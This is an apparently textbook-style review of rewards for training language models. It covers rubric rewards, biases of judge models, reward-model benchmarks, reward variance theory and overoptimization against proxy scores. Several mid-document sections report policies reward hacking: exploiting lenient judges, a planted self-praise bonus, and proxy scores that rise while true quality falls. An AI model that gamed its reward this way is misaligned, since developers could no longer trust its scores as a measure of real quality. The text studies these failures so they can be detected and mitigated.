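A rubric divides one broad judgment into several narrow ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each item $j$ a weight $w_j$. The judge's verdict $c_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With a single item and a program in place of the judge, this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

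Take a request for a letter disputing a hospital bill, and use Gunjal and colleagues' weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls:

| Item | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the disputed charge and its amount | 1.0 (essential) | yes | yes |
| Asks for an itemized statement | 0.7 (important) | yes | yes |
| Gives a date by which to reply | 0.3 (optional) | no | yes |
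| Makes no legal threats | 0.9 (pitfall) | yes | no |
| Score | 2.9 in total | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

Training would favour letter A, which seems right. But a blank page scores 0.31 because it makes no legal threats. A letter that satisfies all four items scores 1 even if it gives the wrong date of treatment, because no item covers the date.

Specialists can write the items, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues mostly had language models write them, usually from a reference answer, and their medical rubrics averaged 7.5 items. In one experiment they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on HealthBench prompts in several ways and tested it on 1,000 others:

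| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade after comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Having the reference answer mattered more than whether a person wrote the rubric items. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it favours policies trained with them. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench responses. The relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is smaller than the gain on HealthBench, but it depends much less on a judge's opinion.

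A fixed list of generic items, such as "response is concise", did worse than items written for each prompt. The weights seem to matter less. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. In the best variant, the judge read the rubric and gave one grade from 1 to 10, which replaced the weighted sum.

Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor pitfalls because they can't foresee a policy's likely mistakes. Careless wording could also be a problem. The researchers say they phrase pitfalls so that satisfying them is good, but one in their published example, about a treatment for acidosis, reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A judge that took this literally would give a response credit for leaving out the warning, with the usual pitfall weight of 0.9.

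Developers can combine rubrics with programmatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that got better results by using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions than by using either alone.

### Errors that judges make

A judge's choice between two responses can depend on which comes first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed judges pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and an early Claude model for 24%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's figure to 77.5%. These models are old and the pairs were hard, so current judges are probably more consistent on ordinary pairs. The usual remedy is still to run every comparison in both orders and count conflicting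 verdicts as ties, which doubles the number of judge calls.

Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) tested this by having a large model from each of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families compare feedback written by smaller models from the same families. The Gemma judge gave Gemma's feedback a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did. The Llama judge favoured its own family by 2.6 points, while the Qwen judge gave Qwen's feedback a win rate 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. These effects are small for an evaluation, but training can amplify them, just as it can amplify a slight preference for agreeable responses.

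Stahl and colleagues swapped the order of every pair and took a majority vote of the three judges. The vote correlated with human ratings of overall quality at 0.38, compared with 0.34 to 0.36 for each judge alone, so combining the judges helped only a little.

With rubrics, the commonest error is leniency. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6:

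| Judge | Agreement with panel, medical | Items wrongly credited, medical | Items wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

The weakest judge wrongly accepted 37.1% of all medical items and wrongly rejected only 1.0%. False acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections.

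### What policies do with those errors

Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 iterations, they measured the share of items newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end the panel rejected most of the policy's apparent gains. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

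The researchers used the judges' written explanations to help sort 53,447 wrongly credited items. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. For instance, if letter A named the charge but not the amount, the correct score would be 0.55, but a lenient judge would give it 0.90. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response implied but never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The stronger judge made far fewer errors, but in similar proportions.

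Text with no useful content can also raise a score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to the score. One judge graded responses against a rubric, and another added 0.5 to the score if it found a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset tested.

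On health questions, training without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In a run on instruction following, the self-praising policy's score on a strict test of that skill fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this grader also gave higher scores to the self-praising style. If so, checking one judge with another could miss the problem.

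The policy took longer to exploit some biases than others. On the instruction-following dataset, it began exploiting a bonus for particular words around step 116, but a bonus for self-praise only around step 478. Early in training, those words were about equally common in good and bad responses, whereas self-praise was more common in bad ones, so the rest of the reward initially discouraged it. These biases were planted, so the experiment doesn't show how often real judges have them.

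Using a better judge is the obvious remedy, but it can be expensive because the judge has to grade every response in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against GPT-4o-mini because Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge they used for checking, cost at least 20 times as much per token. To make the cheap judge harder to exploit, they removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's items at every step. They graded all responses to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so the scores stayed comparable. A policy then can't count on opening every answer with a tidy list to satisfy "well-organized", because that item may have been removed.

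On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. With dropout, which removes grading items at random, the score fell 18.0 or 16.4 points, so most of the decline remained. On medical questions, dropout raised the average score late in training by one or two points. Dropout can fail when several items repeat the same requirement. With three such items, each with a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar items together raises this to 50% and improved the results further.

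Motwani and colleagues changed the criteria over time instead. They began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, always giving the newest criterion half of the total weight. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model with only 4 billion parameters, compared responses in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained policy's stories to the starting model's 73.9% of the time, against 57.5% for a policy trained with ordinary rubric rewards. Human readers preferred the new policy's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, so a model can usefully judge text that is better than what it normally writes. On another writing benchmark, however, the two methods scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3.

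None of these methods adds a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the starting model with the policy they had trained using their stronger medical judge. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

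The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. A policy can satisfy most items of the first kind by writing more. Judge models tend to favour long answers, so that bias can't explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in rubrics before training begins. A developer can also add items that penalise errors, though listing all the ways an answer could go wrong is harder than listing what a good one needs.

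Developers can at least learn when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy has learned to do what the rubric requires without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it requires no other judge. It can't detect a bad rubric, since it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric it was given.

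### Choosing between a judge and a trained scorer

Stahl and colleagues wanted a model to give writers useful feedback on short stories. To score that feedback, they chose to train three small reward models on 1,920 pieces of feedback that people had already rated. The reward models scored whether feedback addresses the story's biggest problem, whether it is specific to the story, and whether following it would help. Five people with writing or editing experience then rated 600 new pieces of feedback. The average of the three scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.38 for the majority vote of the three much larger language models used as judges.

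The scorers' lead was larger on whether feedback would help the writer, at 0.42 against 0.23, but that comparison is less fair because the judges only chose the better feedback overall, while the reward model was trained to score that one quality. The judges were also open models from 2024, and a stronger judge might have closed the gap of 0.05. Still, the small models cost much less to run, and the model they helped train gave better feedback, which raters scored at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the starting model. A policy rewarded only for helpful suggestions scored 4.01, so averaging the three scores equally was not the best choice.

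Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues got the opposite result in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025). They wrote a separate checklist for each instruction, had a judge model score responses on every item, and used programs for items that code could check. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs chosen by these scores. It improved on all five benchmarks they tried. Every alternative, including training on pairs chosen by existing reward models, failed to improve at least one. (Language models grade most of those benchmarks, which may favour the checklists.)

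The tasks probably explain the difference. Good feedback on a story has the same few qualities whatever the story is, and people had rated almost 2,000 examples. Instructions vary much more, from a poem without the letter "e" to a table with four columns. A judge can read such requirements from a checklist, but a reward model must have learned to recognise them from past preferences. Developers may therefore do better with a trained scorer when they have many ratings of one kind of task, and with a judge when requests are varied and ratings are few.

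### Where human judgment enters

A judge model replaces people in scoring individual responses, but people still decide what a good response is. They do this by writing the principles, the rubric, or the reference answers that a model uses to write a rubric.

People also supply the data for checking a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel against medical and scientific experts who had graded the same kind of items. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on F1, a measure lowered by both wrongly credited and wrongly rejected items. Human experts agree with each other at about the same level, so the panel's verdicts are a reasonable reference but can still be wrong.

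Most judges are themselves chat models trained on human preferences, so they can inherit annotators' taste for long or confident answers even when the current run uses no human labels. Using judges from three companies reduces errors peculiar to one model. But if annotators at all three companies tended to miss wrong drug doses in fluent answers, all three judges may miss them too, and it would take an expert with time to look up the doses to catch the mistakes.

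## Which properties of a reward model predict a better policy

A developer could compare candidate reward models by training a policy with each, but that requires a full training run for each one, so developers usually test reward models instead on pairs of responses where they already know which is better. A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of these pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. It is not clear that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy.

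### Measuring accuracy

The first widely used test of this kind was *RewardBench* (2024), which checks whether a reward model scores a good response to a prompt above a bad one. Random scores would be right 50% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six categories, the reward model must give the one correct response a higher score than three wrong ones, so random scores would pass 25% of the time. A reward model that ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would pass about 73% of the time if its errors were independent ($0.9^3$). Leading models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original.

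Five of the six categories cover factual errors, exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, Ties, has prompts with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. It tests whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

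| Scorer | Average | Facts | Exact instructions | Math | Safety | On topic | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 as a judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

These scores are from 2025. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) still listed the Skywork model's 84.1 near the top of its comparison, above the 82.3 of a recent system that grades with rubrics.

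### Accuracy and the trained policy

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the link with real users. The researchers took nine reward models that did well on the first RewardBench. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model's scores determined which became the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. They trained one policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO, then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

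The best policy reached an Arena score of 1216, against 1178 for the starting model, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on pairs from Chatbot Arena predicted votes on the trained policies better than the other measures Frick and colleagues tried, and their benchmark's correlation with the votes was 0.77. Using a reward model's results in its weakest categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

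With nine policies, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The pairs and the votes came from the same website. All nine reward models were near the top of RewardBench, so the negative correlation shows that RewardBench couldn't separate good reward models from each other. It may still separate good ones from bad ones.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness saved at different stages of training. The factuality reward models ranged from 64% to 77% accurate, and the relevance reward models from 49% to 69%.

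The evidence for a paradox is fairly weak, because Chen and colleagues report no correlation coefficient and judged the policies with three other reward models that were only about 70 to 78% accurate. But they noticed that for relevance and completeness, the reward model used to train the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one.

To test best-of-N sampling, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick from 16 responses to each of the same prompts. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose, across seven sets of tasks.

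They then trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models and $\lambda=0.05$. The starting policy, from the supervised stage of Tülu 3, averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Low scores on the reward model benchmark roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the same level as DPO.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped the policy. Malik and colleagues had built these from a different version of the model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tülu 3. Both versions come from the same pretrained Llama model, so even a fairly small difference in the starting model mattered. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used for PPO also hurt the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward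 model to one's own model instead of downloading that reward model.

Papers on several newer benchmarks report closer links to policy quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and GRPO. Accuracy on an older multilingual test explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own test of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of generative reward models' verdicts was a weak predictor of policy quality. A measure that also accounts for whether the reasoning behind a verdict is sound had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one dataset. In both papers, the same people designed the new measure and chose how to judge the policies, which may favour the new measure.

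### Fixed pairs and the policy's own responses

Developers train and select a reward model to predict choices between fixed responses, but they use it to improve a policy. Researchers call this *objective mismatch*. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the resulting difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap".

RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models and some human writers, and some of the models were instructed to make errors. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only responses from the current policy, which are much more alike. A reward model that reliably detects off-topic answers does well on the benchmark, but that doesn't help train a policy that always stays on topic. The policy's responses also change during training, unlike the benchmark's.

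Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, compared reward models' accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs with their accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses. They trained five reward models that differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. The one trained on none of the policy's responses ranked 76.2% of the fixed pairs correctly but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. The one trained entirely on the policy's responses ranked 63.0% of the fixed pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. Choosing by accuracy on the fixed pairs would select the reward model that was worst at ranking the responses it would have to score.

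Accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some of these errors don't harm a policy gradient and a few even help. Its adjusted measures account for how harmful each error is and usually correlate better with policy quality than plain accuracy does, although the correlation can still be weak.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

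Even perfect accuracy on the policy's own responses doesn't guarantee fast learning, because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. The last expression is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy, so responses the policy almost never writes barely affect its value.

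Equal scores give no update, and nearly equal scores give a small one. To see why, subtract $\bar r$ as a baseline in the policy gradient and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big\|^2}$$

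If the reward variance is close to zero, so is the gradient. The expected reward is then nearly flat around the current parameters, so small changes to the policy barely improve it. The KL penalty adds no gradient at the start, when the policy still equals the reference policy.

A small gradient at the start wouldn't matter much if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. Their first theorem concerns the time $t$ that training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a chosen amount:

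$$t\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x')}[r(x',y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the chosen amount, $\lambda$, the maximum length of a response, and how strongly the network's outputs change with its parameters. Making the variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to gains in both the true reward and the proxy reward.

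This is only a lower bound, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. But *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves that for a basic policy gradient without a KL penalty, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the prompt's reward.

### How accurate scores can give slow learning

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, and compare two reward models, P and Q.

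| Response | True reward | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.4 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00085 | 0.0725 |

If the policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, the true reward $r^*$ initially rises at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(r^*(y)-\bar r^*\big)$$

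This gives 0.0021 for P and 0.0119 for Q. Training with Q raises the true reward about 5.6 times as fast, even though Q reverses the order of the three worse responses. This is because Q scores A far above the rest, and moving probability to A raises the true reward the most.

Multiplying P's scores by ten would make P the faster of the two. Razin and colleagues therefore put all the reward models in their experiments on the same scale before comparing variances. An accurate reward model can still have low variance for a particular policy. For example, it might give 1 to a brilliant answer and −1 to gibberish. If the policy never writes either, its answers might all score between 0.46 and 0.54.

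Versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation would remove even this problem, because they rescale the scores for each prompt separately. The argument therefore matters most for algorithms that skip this step.

The second theorem shows that a very inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. Suppose there are 100 possible responses, and a reward model ranks one good response first and the other 99 in exactly reverse order. It ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%. If its score for the good response is far enough above the rest, training still reaches a chosen gain in true reward in a time at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the initial probability of that response. With a perfectly accurate reward model whose variance is low, the same gain can take arbitrarily long.

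At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning, but Razin and colleagues don't conclude that accuracy is harmful. More accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit, and a perfectly accurate one is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues found that accuracy was much more closely linked to performance in best-of-N sampling than in PPO.

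A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model separates bad essays from passable ones but scores all good essays nearly the same, while another separates good essays from excellent ones but scores all weaker essays alike. The first has high variance for a weak policy and the second for a strong policy, so neither is the better choice for both. Low variance might also explain the poor results with reward models of a different ancestry, although Malik and colleagues didn't test this.

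The theory simplifies real training in two main ways. The second and third theorems assume a *tabular* policy, which has a separate number for each response, as in the example. A real language model shares its parameters among all responses. All three theorems also assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a few samples.

### Experiments on variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and treated the scores of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. Besides the five reward models trained on different mixtures of pairs, they built one that ranked all responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. They trained policies with RLOO, a policy gradient method whose baseline is the average score of the other responses to the prompt.

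| | All pairs from the policy | Half | None | Perfect ranking, small differences | True reward itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.555 | 0.314 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 64.0% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on fixed pairs | 63.0% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |

A reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but gave them only slightly different rewards raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. However, gains from such proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse in longer training. At any given level of true reward, policies trained with more accurate reward models had usually moved less far from the reference policy.

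After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The gain in true reward had a correlation of −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and 0.94 with a measure that averaged accuracy and variance.

The negative figure for accuracy depends on the artificial reward model, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Among the five reward models trained normally, accuracy on the policy's responses and reward variance rise and fall together, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The comparison with the perfectly accurate scorers separates them and shows that low variance can slow learning, but it doesn't show how often a developer would encounter an accurate reward model with such low variance in practice.

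A second experiment used four public reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with up to 3 billion. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. The one with the lowest score on the first RewardBench had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, so those gains didn't produce the highest true reward.

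### Differences between equally good responses

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reply that the source of the variance matters more than its size. If asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a policy could correctly answer Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, or Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. One Skywork reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 but Farah −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

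A standard identity makes the argument precise. If $u$ is a response's true quality, in a limited number of grades, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[r]=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid u]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid u)\big]$$

The first term comes from differences between grades and trains the policy to write better responses. The second comes from differences within a grade and trains the policy towards whatever else affects the score. If the policy already answers a prompt correctly every time, all the variance may be within a grade. Training then favours famous players over doubles specialists, or one tone over another. These errors are systematic, so they don't average out.

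Viswanathan and colleagues split accuracy into two measures. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that a better response scores higher than a worse one by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good responses score within $\varepsilon$ of each other. If the average scores of neighbouring grades are one unit apart, and each score has an error spread evenly between −½ and ½, every better response outscores every worse one. Yet two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score. Allowing a tolerance helps, but it also makes some real differences count as ties:

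$$\text{discriminative ability}=1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2},\qquad \text{specificity}=\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$$

The first formula applies to neighbouring grades. The average of the two measures reaches its maximum of 5/6 at $\varepsilon=2/3$. With two grades, replacing each score above the midpoint with 1 and every other score with 0 brings both measures to 1.

Real scores have no known midpoint, so the method estimates which differences are too small to trust. It runs the reward model four times on each response, switching off a random 2% of the network's units each time, and measures how much the score varies. It then groups responses so that every pair in a group is likely to differ in score by less than a threshold, and replaces each response's score with its group's rank.

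Suppose three responses score 12, 9 and 2, each score has a standard deviation of 3, the threshold is 10 and the required probability is 80%. The first two scores have a 95% probability of differing by less than 10, so those responses form a group. The probability is 76% for the second and third and 50% for the first and third, so the third stays separate. The rewards become 1, 1 and 0. This processing made GRPO training take about 15% longer.

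On the Ties category of RewardBench 2, grouping raised the specificity of all four reward models tested. For one of them, GRM, specificity rose from 41.4% to 78.5%, while discriminative ability fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. The benchmark's usual standard requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one. By that standard, GRM's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 35.3%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

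They then trained policies to see whether grouping helped. In one experiment, they built preference data in which 80% of pairs compared a response that followed an instruction with one that didn't. In the other 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the resulting reward model's raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. With grouped scores, the policy hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions. Limiting extreme scores without grouping them worked well when 10% of pairs rewarded hedging, but failed badly at 20%.

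With four existing reward models, three test sets and two values of $\lambda$, grouping gave clearly better results in 10 of 24 comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues count the other 14 as no significant change, including a drop from 51.6% to 33.4% on MATH problems. In that case, one of only three runs answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question, which made the margin of error very large. Runs with raw scores also failed this way. In some of the comparisons where grouping did better, the policy still ended up worse than it started. With GRM and $\lambda=0.01$, its MATH score fell from 47.2% to 45.9% with grouping and to 39.5% without it. All these experiments used one 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GRPO.

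Both papers argue that accuracy alone is not a sufficient test of a reward model, and both favor large score differences between the good and bad responses that a policy actually writes. They disagree about prompts where all the policy's responses are equally good. By Razin and colleagues' measure, a reward model gives the policy more to learn from if it spreads out the scores of these responses. Viswanathan and colleagues want the responses to get the same score, even though the policy then learns nothing from the prompt. They concede that grouping responses this way could slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach.

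The experiments of Razin and colleagues can't settle this because they used ArmoRM as the true reward. ArmoRM gives nearly every response a different score, and the experiments treated every difference in score as a real difference in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues also tested ArmoRM, and on the Ties prompts it gave clearly different scores to equally good answers about 65% of the time. Some of what counted as progress in the first paper would therefore count as error in the second.

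## What happens when a policy is optimized hard against an imperfect score

Even if the score is rarely wrong, a long training run or a weak KL penalty can lead the policy to write mostly responses that are scored too highly. This follows from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$.

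Suppose 99.9% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are ordinary and score 1. The other 0.1% are bad, but the reward model mistakenly scores them 5. With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad response by $e^{4/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=1$ this factor is about 55, and about 5% of the optimal policy's responses are bad. Halving $\lambda$ squares the factor, so at $\lambda=0.5$ it is about 2,980 and about 75% of responses are bad. Annotators who had read 500 of the reference policy's responses would probably not have seen a bad one.

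Quality never rises in this example, only falls, because the scores contain nothing useful to learn. Now suppose that 10% of the reference policy's responses are good and correctly score 2, 89.9% are ordinary and correctly score 1, and 0.1% are bad. The bad ones still score 5, but their true reward is 0.

| $\lambda$ | Ordinary | Good | Bad | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
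| Before training | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 15.4% | 0.7% | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 73.4% | 22.2% | 4.5% | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 16.0% | 64.5% | 3.74 | 0.51 |

At first the policy mostly shifts from ordinary responses to good ones, so both the proxy reward and the true reward rise. Then bad responses become dominant, and the proxy reward climbs faster than before while the true reward falls below its starting value. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would think the last row was the best result.

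### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring this effect with human judges would take a great many labels, because people would have to judge the policy again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this *gold* reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimized policies against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

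They used two methods of optimization, PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so picking from 1,000 responses corresponds to about 5.9 nats and picking from 60,000 to about 10. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

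The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ the damage that later outweighs it. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

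To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative to zero:

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the gain peaks at $d^*=e\approx2.72$, or a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats, where it equals $\beta d^*\approx1.36$. It falls back to zero at about 54.6 nats, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

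Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly depended on size. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, whereas training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

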